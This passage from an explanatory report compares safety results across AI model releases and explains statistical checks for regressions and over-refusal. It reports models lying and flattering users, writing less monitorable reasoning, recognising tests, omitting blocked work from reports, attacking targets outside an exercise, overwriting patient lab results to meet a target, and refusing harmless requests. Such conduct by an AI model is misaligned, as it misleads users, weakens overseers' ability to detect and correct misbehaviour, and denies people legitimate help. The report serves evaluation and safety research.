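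The dishonesty figures in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) come from MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that separates lies from mistakes. The tester puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, records its answer, and then asks in a neutral setting what the model believes. An answer counts as a lie only if the model's beliefs are consistent and the answer contradicts them. The 49% rate is just under the 50% ceiling xAI had set.

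In the sycophancy test, the user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. For example, a user asks which element sodium bicarbonate contains besides sodium, carbon and oxygen, and suggests nitrogen. A sycophantic model agrees, although the answer is hydrogen. The rate of sycophantic answers nearly tripled in the Thinking version and more than tripled in the other version. xAI ran these tests with the instructions it gives the model in its product, so the results should be closer to what users experience than tests of the model without them.

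xAI described the new model's conversation as more natural and fluid, and users preferred it to its predecessor in blind comparisons. Grok 4.1 also failed every time in a game that tests whether a model can manipulate another into saying a secret word, whereas Grok 4 had won 13% of the time. xAI took this as a sign that the model posed little risk of advanced persuasion.

Readers can't tell from the model card whether Grok 4.1 became better or worse at refusing harmful requests. The Thinking version answered 7% of them and the other version answered 5%, but xAI found that its earlier cards had mistakenly covered only the English prompts, so the older figures are not comparable. xAI says it trains its models not to refuse merely sensitive or controversial questions, but it gives no over-refusal rate.

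xAI does not mention that dishonesty and sycophancy had risen. It says that training the model to be honest reduced lying, and that similar training reduced sycophancy. This can be true even though both rates were higher than Grok 4's. The training may have lowered them from an even higher level that the rest of Grok 4.1's development had produced. To show that, xAI would need to publish the rates for a version without the training.

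xAI therefore did not present the losses as the price of a more likeable model, and that link is an inference. It is a plausible one for sycophancy. xAI trained Grok 4.1 partly on human feedback, and people often enjoy being agreed with, as OpenAI learned in April 2025 when it withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o. If that is what happened, some of the gain in user preference was really the same thing as the loss in safety. A student who hears that nitrogen is correct may rate the conversation highly and then fail the exam.

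The honesty and sycophancy training was xAI's only stated remedy for these two problems. The company promised further work only on refusals and input filters.

### GPT-6 Astra (September 2026)

GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on most of the safety measures OpenAI reported. The main exception was monitorability, which got worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, listed this decline among the seven most important things to know about the release.

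OpenAI called the drop substantial. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, and so did a monitor that could also see the model's actions. For the first monitor, most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. Astra was also much better at controlling what its reasoning looked like. When tests asked for a particular style of reasoning, it complied 60.9% of the time at a typical length, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI considers this undesirable because a model with such control could make its reasoning misleading.

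OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, up from 59% for Sol. In simulated office software, the share of tasks with a harmful or unauthorized outcome fell from 18.8% to 3.4%. When the models were given the default customer instructions to seek approval, it fell from 8% to 3%. Astra was less monitorable, but it also refused fewer harmless requests and handled harmful ones more safely, so this was not the usual trade of safety for fewer refusals.

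#### OpenAI's reason for going ahead

OpenAI said it was "confident in still deploying" Astra because the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. It regards a model's good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer that also helps researchers see what the model is doing. By this reasoning, a model that behaves better can be safer overall even if it is harder to monitor.

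Some of the behaviour measurements that the argument relies on depend on the chain of thought. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models, and its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Because OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, less revealing reasoning could have lowered Astra's count even if the two models had acted alike. The office software results are stronger evidence because they concern what the models did.

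Astra also wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test more often than Sol did, in 9.6% of the replayed tasks compared with 2.8%. A model that suspects a test may behave better, so OpenAI removed the tasks where either model had mentioned this suspicion. It still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra. The check is sensible, but it misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

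Outside testers were more cautious. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because its testing time was short and Astra so often mentioned being in a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly forbade it. This shows that a problem remained, but not whether it had grown, because the institute gave no matching figures for Sol.

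Together, the results make it likely that Astra behaves better than Sol, but the size of the improvement is less certain than the headline figures suggest. That uncertainty is harder to resolve with a less monitorable model.

#### The cause and the response

OpenAI was still investigating the cause of the loss and did not present it as a trade-off for helpfulness. It was fairly confident that it had not put direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it during training. It found that Astra's greater control over its reasoning accompanied a growing ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning down. Shorter reasoning generally makes answers faster and cheaper, so part of the loss may share a cause with something customers value, but this is an inference.

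In response, OpenAI extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all outside use in which Astra operates software tools, which it said required significant computing resources. Its monitors in the released product analyse the model's actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI also began developing monitoring methods that do not rely on written reasoning, and said it would not accept further losses beyond an unstated limit. It warned that if future models declined in the same way, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

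Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to describe the weaknesses of its alignment tests in more detail. It added that a model that shows no failures in a test may still fail elsewhere. Customers who decided on launch day did not have this warning.

### GPT-6.2 (November 2026)

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November. Both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks during development or testing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes OpenAI's safety overview, which mentions the regression but does not quantify it.

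According to the overview, both models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, for example by not telling a user that part of a job had been blocked. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests, and in some tests it was harder to monitor through its chain of thought. Monitorability had therefore declined again within eleven weeks of OpenAI's promise to set a limit. On most alignment tests, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra.

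According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models give better results on demanding tasks while producing less text, which lowers costs for businesses. The overview does not connect these gains with the drop in jailbreak resistance.

OpenAI responded by adjusting the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, presumably to make them stricter. If so, it gave up some helpfulness to limit the loss in safety, and a security engineer with a legitimate question may now get a refusal that GPT-6 Astra would not have given. Stricter boundaries also don't directly fix the models' weaker jailbreak resistance, because they change which requests the models should refuse rather than whether the models keep refusing when someone tries to jailbreak them. Mowshowitz describes the regression as partly mitigated.

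Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for reporting the regression plainly but is less reassured by the steady alignment scores. He expects that as models improve, they will become harder to control and tests will become more misleading, so he takes an unchanged score as a sign that alignment is falling behind. The scores alone cannot settle whether he is right, but it would help to know how the models behave in real use, where they have fewer cues that they are being tested.

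### The releases compared

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is closer than most of these releases to a direct exchange of safety for fewer refusals. Across the OpenAI and xAI releases, the benefits varied more widely, from warmer conversation to cheaper answers, and the companies seldom measured them alongside the loss in safety.

| Model | What got worse | What got better | What the developer did | Link to helpfulness |
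|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | "Light" or "slight" losses on harassment, hate, sexual content, emotional reliance and other categories, varying by version | Conversation, instruction following, jailbreak resistance (Instant); mental health (Thinking) | Promised improvements and kept measuring live use | Reader's inference |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Hate violations 10.3% to 19.8%; jailbreak failures 2.4% to 12.2%; fewer refusals of sexualized text | Mental health violations 11.7% to 0.5%; self-harm 7.5% to 6.2% | Added safeguards in ChatGPT for sexualized text; promised to investigate jailbreaks | Reader's inference |
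| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Answers about missing images 34.3% to 88.8% under strict formatting | Deception in live use 7.7% to 1.6%; ten of eleven content categories | Investigated and explained the result | OpenAI blamed instruction following for part of it |
| Grok 4.1 | Dishonesty 43% to 49% or 46%; sycophancy 7% to 19% or 23% | More natural conversation; users preferred it | Trained for honesty and against sycophancy; did not mention the rises | Reader's inference |
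| GPT-6 Astra | "Substantial" loss of monitorability | Respect for restrictions, jailbreak resistance, fewer needless refusals | Extended monitoring to outside use of tools | Reader's inference |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Jailbreak resistance, with no figure in the overview; more omission of known obstacles | Better results on demanding tasks at lower cost | Adjusted refusal boundaries for high-risk requests | Reader's inference |

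## Checking whether a measured drop is real

A new model can get a worse safety score without being less safe. The developer may have changed the test between models, used too few prompts, or relied on a grader that treats the two models differently. A real drop may matter little if the test covers situations that users rarely meet. The checks below follow that order, because statistical analysis is of little use if the two models were given different tests.

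### The same prompts and settings

xAI could not compare Grok 4.1's refusals with Grok 4's, because its earlier results covered only the English prompts. Running Grok 4 on all six languages in the test would have restored the comparison.

The settings used in a safety test matter as much as the prompts. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked it unrelated questions on topics such as accepting human oversight. When the model reasoned before answering, it seemed no worse than a version trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, it got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice grew. A developer that tested only with reasoning on would have missed this problem, which would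 then have affected customers who turned reasoning off to save money. Kaplan damaged the model on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary releases, but it is a good reason to test with reasoning both on and off.

A developer can also run the same test twice on the old model and compare the scores, which Kaplan calls a null test. The scores should be close, and any larger difference is noise. If they differ by three points, a four-point rise for the new model is weak evidence of a regression.

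### Enough prompts

Suppose the old model breaks policy on 5.0% of prompts and the new one on 9.1%. The prompts are only a sample of those the developer could have used, and another sample would give somewhat different rates. The standard error measures how much the difference between the two rates typically varies by chance. With *n* prompts per model and violation rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, it is:

√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

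The measured difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. If the developer repeated the test many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true difference.

| Prompts per model | Measured rise | Standard error | 95% interval for the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.1 points | 1.1 points | 1.9 to 6.3 points |
| 200 | 4.1 points | 2.6 points | −0.9 to 9.1 points |

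With 1,000 prompts, the developer can be fairly confident that the new model is worse. With 200, the confidence interval for the change includes zero, so the same rise is not statistically significant, though the best estimate is still that violations have nearly doubled.

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but in many test sets they are not. A developer learns much less from ten rewordings of one question than from ten different questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that the correct standard error was about 1.9 times the simple formula's result on a mathematics test that repeats the same questions in many languages, and three times the formula's result on a reading test. Multilingual safety tests made of translations may have the same problem, so a developer should report how many different prompts it wrote as well as the total.

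### Why "no significant regression" is not enough

A small test makes it easy to find no significant regression. If both models broke policy on 5.0% of 200 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −4.3 to +4.3 points. The developer could truthfully report no significant change, even though the true violation rate might have nearly doubled.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored worse than GPT-5.4 Thinking in six of nine categories on the company's deliberately difficult prompts. For extremism, the violation rate rose from 0% to 7.5%. OpenAI wrote that the regressions were not statistically significant "for most categories", but did not say which were the exceptions or how many prompts each category contained, so readers can't tell whether the extremism increase is real. A rate of 7.5% could mean three violations in 40 prompts, which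 could easily be chance, or 30 in 400, which would almost certainly be a real change.

In a non-inferiority test, the developer must show that the new model is not worse by more than a margin set in advance. The model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the increase in violation rate lies below that margin. Suppose the margin is 2 points and the violation rate goes from 5.0% to 5.1% on 1,000 prompts, a difference of one answer. The interval runs from −1.82 to 2.02 points, so the model narrowly fails. The sample was too small to rule out a rise of more than 2 points, but the result does not show that the new model is worse.

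A model exactly as safe as its predecessor needs about 1,900 prompts for an 80% chance of passing this test. The outcome also depends on how much confidence the developer demands. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of passing a model exactly at the margin, instead of 2.5%, the upper limit is 1.71 points and the model being tested passes. The developer should therefore fix both the margin and the confidence level before seeing the results.

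*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulated two release rules on a new model whose loss was just over the permitted limit. With 512 test results, a rule that released the model unless it found significant harm let it through 92.7% of the time. A non-inferiority test let it through 2.9% of the time. When the simulated test had 32 categories and the loss was in only one, the figures were 99.7% and 2.6%. The first rule did worse with more categories because it required stronger evidence of harm in each one to avoid false alarms, which made the real loss harder to detect.

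The first rule can also fail badly on losses well over the limit, which are easier to detect than those barely over it. In another of their calculations, with a noisy test and a loss four times the limit, the first rule still allowed the release 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the non-inferiority test.

Developers often compare several candidate versions before a release. If a developer tests them all on the same prompts and picks one that passes, that candidate may have passed by luck. In a simulation with 100 harmful candidates, Zhang and colleagues found that at least one passed 97.5% of the time, even under a non-inferiority test. Correcting for the number of candidates cut this to 3.0%. A developer can also avoid this problem by choosing the candidate on one set of prompts and testing it on a fresh set.

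The stricter test needs more data. When the same researchers applied their procedure to real models that recognize handwritten digits, they had too little test data, so the procedure kept the old model every time. A developer that adopts a non-inferiority test without also writing more prompts will reject good models along with bad ones.

### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

The calculations so far treat the two models' results as separate samples. If both models answered the same prompts, the developer can measure the drop more precisely by comparing their results on each prompt. Some prompts cause almost any model to fail and others almost none, and pairing the results removes that variation from the comparison.

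In the example with 1,000 prompts, the old model failed on 50 and the new one on 91. Suppose that both failed on 40 of the same prompts, so that 10 caught only the old model and 51 only the new one. If *b* and *c* are these last two numbers, the standard error of the difference is:

√( *b* + *c* − (*c* − *b*)²/*n* ) / *n*

This narrows the interval from 1.9 to 6.3 points down to 2.6 to 5.6. At the same rates, even 200 prompts would give an interval of 0.7 to 7.5, which no longer includes zero. Pairing can also change the result for the model that narrowly failed the non-inferiority test. If 40 of its 51 failures were on prompts that the old model also failed, the upper limit falls from 2.02 points to about 1.0, and the model passes easily.

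The gain from pairing depends on how often the models fail on the same prompts. It is smaller if each model's answers vary a lot between attempts, but the developer can reduce that variation by averaging several answers to each prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives figures for a 164-question test on which a model scores about 50%. For a difference between two models to be significant, it must be about 11 points without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging.

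To do this calculation, outsiders need to know how many prompts only the old model failed and how many only the new model failed, in addition to the two violation rates. A developer could add both counts to a model card without revealing any prompts.

### Grader errors in both directions

Reviewing flagged answers can find a grader's false positives but not its false negatives (harmful answers that it passed). In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reported that violations on the hate test had risen from 5.7% to 13.2%, then traced the new model's low score to requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policy allows. That check was useful, but a company that investigates only the categories that got worse will find grading mistakes that make the new model look bad and miss those that make it look good.

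*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared a grader with human reviewers on 5,000 decisions about whether an answer was harmful.

| | Reviewers judged harmful | Reviewers judged harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Grader flagged | 70 | 233 |
| Grader passed | 76 | 4,621 |

The reviewers found 146 harmful cases, while the grader flagged 303. If a developer had reviewed only the flagged answers, it would have thrown out the 233 false positives and reported 70 harmful cases, fewer than half of the actual total. Google's manual review of Gemini 2.5 Flash has the same weakness if its staff read only flagged answers.

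Finding false negatives requires reading a random sample of the answers the grader passed. Suppose the grader passes 909 of a model's 1,000 answers, and reviewers find two violations in a sample of 100. That suggests the grader missed about 18 violations. Even if reviewers found none, the true number could plausibly be as high as 27, so a small sample cannot show that the grader misses nothing.

Of the 76 harmful cases that the grader missed, 63 presented the material as education or explanation. A model that has been made more helpful may explain more and refuse less, and so produce more violations of the kind that graders miss. Error rates can also vary with writing style and subject. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful answers that a grader missed by as much as 24 percentage points. *LLM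 Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI graders are more reliable on overt harm such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance.

Human labels allow the developer to correct the violation rate as well as find individual mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the raw rate from an imperfect grader is generally biased, and estimates the grader's error rates from a set of answers that people have labelled. The corrected rate is:

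(measured rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The true positive rate is the share of real violations that the grader catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Suppose the grader catches 80% of violations and flags 3% of harmless answers. After correction for these errors, the measured violation rates of 5.0% and 9.1% become 2.6% and 7.9%. The real rise is 5.3 points rather than the measured 4.1, so the grader's errors had hidden part of the regression. But if the grader flags 7% of the new model's harmless answers, that model's corrected rate is only 2.9%, and almost the whole regression disappears. The developer therefore needs to know the grader's error rates for each model separately.

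Researchers differ on how much uncertainty graders add. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that, in its safety and political ideology tests, standard errors that ignored the choice of grader and the wording of the grader's instructions were 53% to 70% too small, so correct ones would be roughly two to three times as large. Widening the unpaired interval in the 1,000-prompt example by that full amount would make it include zero. Kaplan found that most of the noise in his comparisons came from the models' own answers, so adding questions improved precision more than a better grader would.

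These findings are compatible, because Kaplan used the same grader before and after each change. A grader that is equally harsh on both models distorts the difference between their scores much less than it distorts either score. Kaplan points out that using the same grader does not help if it cannot detect the kind of behaviour that changed.

### Hard tests and real use

Even a real regression on a test may be a poor guide to ordinary use. GPT-5.5 broke OpenAI's harassment policy on 17.8% of the deliberately hard prompts. On conversations resembling ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of its replies would be marked as potential violations, without accounting for safeguards outside the model. The hard test produces enough failures to compare two models, but it can't be used to estimate how many users will see a failure.

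Live A/B tests measure real use, but they need a lot of data when harm is rare. Suppose a new model doubles a violation rate of 0.056%. In 10,000 replies from each model, the developer would expect about 6 violations from the old one and 11 from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. With 100,000 replies each, it would expect 56 and 112, which is clear evidence of a real difference. Grader errors make the comparison harder, since wrongly flagging just 0.1% of harmless replies would produce about 100 false alarms in 100,000 replies, more than the old model's real violations.

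OpenAI's early A/B results for GPT-5.1 had wide error bars for this reason. Averages from live use can also hide a serious problem, because a model that handles suicidal users badly in very long conversations may barely change the overall rate. A regression on the hard test therefore deserves attention even if the A/B test shows no change.

OpenAI has developed a method that falls between the two. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, removed identifying details and had the new model write the next reply. Developers can do this before release, without exposing anyone to the new model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted 92% of the time whether error rates would rise or fall in tests with GPT-5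 models.

Having a model rewrite the replies in past conversations predicts large changes in violation rates better than exact rates. When OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrite replies from its own traffic, the violation rates sometimes differed from those in the original conversations. This was in effect a null test, since the same model wrote both sets of replies, so the differences revealed a bias in the method. Outsiders can try something similar with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. OpenAI tested this on about 100,000 of them, but warned that older conversations may not reveal the same failures because people now use AI differently.

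### Independent comparisons of successive models

Outside researchers can avoid some of these problems by running old and new models on one fixed test. Li, Fung and colleagues did this for nine product families in the 2026 version of *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. Their benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios in which an AI agent is under pressure to meet a target and can do so by breaking a rule. In one, the agent must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model overwrote the lab results of the other 25 patients to make them qualify.

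Each model attempted every scenario twice, under differently worded instructions. Four AI models graded the attempts, though none graded its own. The table shows the share of attempts with an intentional violation, and the intervals are for paired differences.

| Family | Old model | New model | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (4.1 to 4.20) | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 | 11.3 to 34.8 |
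| GPT (5.1 to 5.5) | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 | 4.9 to 26.2 |
| Qwen, small | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 | −11.8 to 21.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 | −11.2 to 15.0 |
| Claude Opus (4.5 to 4.7) | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 | −3.9 to 0.0 |
| GLM | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 | −20.0 to 9.3 |
| MiniMax M | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 | −15.0 to 1.8 |
| Qwen, large | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 | −22.3 to 9.6 |
| Gemini Pro (3.0 to 3.1) | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 | −26.0 to 2.3 |

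Four successors did worse and five did better, but only the rises for Grok and GPT are clearly more than chance. With a non-inferiority margin of 2 points, only Claude Opus and MiniMax would pass. Gemini Pro would narrowly fail despite its large improvement, because 40 scenarios are too few to rule out a small rise.

The GPT comparison skips the versions between 5.1 and 5.5, so it does not show which release caused the rise. Li and colleagues also did not have humans check the grades, and they describe the benchmark as a stress test that cannot estimate how often agents misbehave in real use. The benchmark does not measure over-refusal, so it cannot show whether Grok or GPT became more helpful in exchange.

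Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, used human graders instead. Professional testers wrote 726 prompts, half of them with images, to draw out harmful answers. The researchers gave the same prompts to four models and later to their successors. The graders made 82,256 ratings without knowing which model had written each answer. The share of successful attacks rose from 19% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, and from 9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fell from 62% to 55% for Mistral's Pixtral models and from 39% to 34% for Alibaba's Qwen models.

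The newer GPT and Claude models also refused less often, which is consistent with trading safety for helpfulness. But the study used only attack prompts, so it does not show whether these models refused fewer harmless requests.

The size of the changes is uncertain for two reasons. A team of 17 people rated the older models and a team of 12 rated the newer ones, so part of the change could come from one team rating more strictly than the other. Having the second team re-rate some of the old answers would have shown how much. The paper also reports two different success rates for text-only attacks on GPT-4o. The appendix gives 30%, which is the source of the overall 19%, while the main text gives 4.3%. GPT-5 did slightly better than GPT-4o on these attacks if the 30% figure is correct, but much worse if the 4.3% figure is.

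*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) found newer models safer at controlling a simulated hospital robot in a patient's room. The researchers gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm, and 270 harmless versions of them. Violation rates fell consistently with release date among Claude and GPT models, and less clearly among Gemini and Qwen models. One GPT model graded all the answers, and the researchers checked only 45 by hand. GPT models had also written nearly all the instructions, so a bias shared within that family could have affected the results.

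The robot study and Ford and colleagues' study seem to disagree about Claude, but they tested different versions on different tasks. The robot study used plain orders to a robot, while Ford and colleagues used prompts designed to trick a chatbot. In the robot study, two of the newest Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, refused 33.5% and 25.9% of the harmless instructions, more than other Claude models did. Across the seven Claude models tested, those with fewer violations generally refused more harmless instructions. Claude therefore gave up some helpfulness for its lower violation rates on the robot test, whereas its higher rates on the chatbot attacks came with fewer refusals.

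## Reducing over-refusal, and whether it must cost safety

Developers have reported large cuts in over-refusal since 2024. Some of the new models also refused more of the harmful requests in testing, while others answered more of them. Reducing over-refusal therefore does not always make a model less safe, and a developer that blames a safety regression on it has to show that it was the cause.

### What developers announced

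Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (March 2024) says that trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness "inevitably arise" as training becomes more complex. A model trained to be responsive may share dangerous information, and one trained too hard to avoid harm may refuse innocent requests. Claude 3 Opus refused 9% of about 200 harmless prompts in the public test XSTest, down from 35.1% for Claude 2.1.

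Anthropic also used customer feedback to build a test from prompts that Claude 2.1 had needlessly refused. Such a test helps developers find faults to fix, but it exaggerates progress. Developers chose the prompts because the old model had failed on them, so almost any new model will do better.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed in June 2024. According to Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum*, it made fewer incorrect refusals and more correct ones than Opus. The trade-off that Anthropic had called inevitable did not appear between these two models.

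It did show up in the next comparison. In February 2025 Anthropic announced that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reduced unnecessary refusals by 45%. That figure is for the model's standard mode, and the reduction was 31% when the model reasoned at length before answering. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* gives a fuller breakdown for standard mode, based on test prompts, many of which were harmful or borderline.

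| Type of response | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answer | 24.7% | 35.6% | +10.9 |
| Appropriate refusal | 52.3% | 51.3% | −1.0 |
| Unnecessary refusal | 22.8% | 12.5% | −10.3 |
| Policy violation | 0.2% | 0.6% | +0.4 |

Out of every 1,000 responses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 103 fewer unnecessary refusals than the earlier model and 4 more violations, or about 26 fewer refusals for each additional violation. Anthropic described the violation rate as low. It was low for both models, but it tripled with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

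Anthropic decided whether a refusal was unnecessary by having a different model write several answers that were as helpful as possible. If at least one of them helped without breaking policy, the refusal counted as unnecessary. With this method, the developer doesn't have to label every prompt in advance as harmful or harmless. But some refusals count as appropriate only because the other model failed to find a helpful answer within policy.

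Meta gave a different reason for reducing refusals. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, 404 Media reported. Meta said the refusal rate on such topics fell from 7% for Llama 3.3 to below 2% for Llama 4, according to Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025). Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Axios that the move was a "blatant ideological play" to please the Trump administration. The figure covers only willingness to discuss contested subjects, so it doesn't show how Llama 4 handled dangerous requests.

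OpenAI and xAI set out policies rather than measurements. In February 2025 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, citing intellectual freedom. The new version encouraged thoughtful answers to politically and culturally sensitive questions, while still ruling out content such as detailed bomb-making instructions. xAI's policy on sensitive and controversial questions is similar.

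### Refusal policy in 2026

Developers now tend to let their models discuss more subjects while placing tighter restrictions on a few dangerous ones, mainly biology and hacking. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 1,350 pairs of requests that asked for the same thing from opposite political sides, and found that it refused less often than Sonnet 5. But Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 broader safeguards than Opus 5, and says these safeguards limit biology research that could do good as well as harm.

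Strictness can also depend on the user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) from users flagged as potentially high-risk. If OpenAI measures over-refusal only under ordinary conditions, it will miss cases where the model refuses harmless requests from these users.

Tighter restrictions have brought complaints. In June 2026 customers found that Claude Fable 5 was refusing harmless questions, according to the news report *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, and Anthropic promised to reduce such mistakes as quickly as it could. The same month, Fortune (2026) reported a backlash over a passage in the model's 319-page system card about silently switching users to a less capable model for some requests about advanced AI development. A test that counts only refusals would record this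 as an answer, though the user got worse help than expected.

Some reluctance to answer depends on which government is being discussed. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a July 2026 study by the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms, covers models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found them significantly less likely to criticize governments that restrict free expression. A developer could reduce over-refusal on questions that merely sound violent without fixing this problem.

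### How testers measure over-refusal

Two public tests established the practice of testing for over-refusal and safety together. XSTest has 450 prompts and pairs harmless ones that sound dangerous with unsafe ones that closely resemble them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* now lists the test as saturated, which means that models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them well. OR-Bench has about 80,000 prompts, including harmless but sensitive ones that models tend to refuse and toxic ones that they should refuse.

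The scoring method can affect results as much as the prompts do. In the sample described in Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench*, a program searches each response for typical refusal phrases and marks a reply to a toxic prompt as unsafe if it finds none. A model that responds to a request for racist jokes by explaining why such jokes hurt people could be marked unsafe. Vague evasions in response to a harmless question could also be counted as an answer. The method needs little compute and is consistent, but it penalizes the partial and redirecting answers that newer models are trained to give.

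Al Hasan and Biswas used AI graders instead, and the results of their audit depended heavily on the choice of test. Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but only 1.6% of those in XSTest, while Teuken-7B refused 4.6% in OR-Bench and 11.1% in XSTest. A developer could therefore make either model look more cautious than the other by choosing which test to report.

The audit also found that over-refusal is much easier to measure than harm. Two graders from different model families agreed almost perfectly about which models over-refused (a correlation of 0.99) but only weakly about which gave harmful answers (0.36). On one test, the first grader judged 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to toxic prompts harmful, and the second judged 1.12% harmful. Most disagreements involved answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help. A developer can therefore be confident that refusals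 fell but have only a vague idea of how far violations rose.

Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 5.5 as a coding agent and reported its results on harmful and permitted requests separately, which makes it clear that both improved over Haiku 4.5. The company gave the model 61 harmful requests, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as checking a website for weaknesses, and ran each ten times. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the harmful requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones, up from 88.7%. The exact rates are uncertain because the test had only 61 requests of each kind.

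### What a combined score can hide

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched in December 2026, is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. Artificial Analysis gives more weight to refusing harmful requests because of the kinds of harm involved. One of the index's five tests is adapted from FORTRESS, which Scale Labs designed to measure both over-refusal and resistance to misuse. Earlier benchmarks had often tested the two separately.

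A combined score can stay the same while safety gets worse. For example, a hypothetical index might give 70% of the weight to refusing harmful requests and 30% to answering harmless ones.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 84% |
| Harmless requests answered | 80% | 94% |
| Combined score | 87 | 87 |

The new model gives harmful answers to 16% of harmful requests instead of 10%, but its score is unchanged. If it had answered 95% of the harmless requests, its score would have risen. With these weights, a gain of 2.3 points on harmless requests offsets a loss of one point on harmful ones. The weights are a judgement about how much extra help justifies a given amount of harm, and a hospital and a fiction-writing service could reasonably choose different ones.

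Averaging across subjects can also hide a loss of safety. On a test of hateful content, Airavata-7B gave harmful answers to 4.2% of toxic prompts overall but to 9.0% of those about people with mental disabilities. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that the safety of larger models also varied, depending on the language, the type of input and the method of evaluation.

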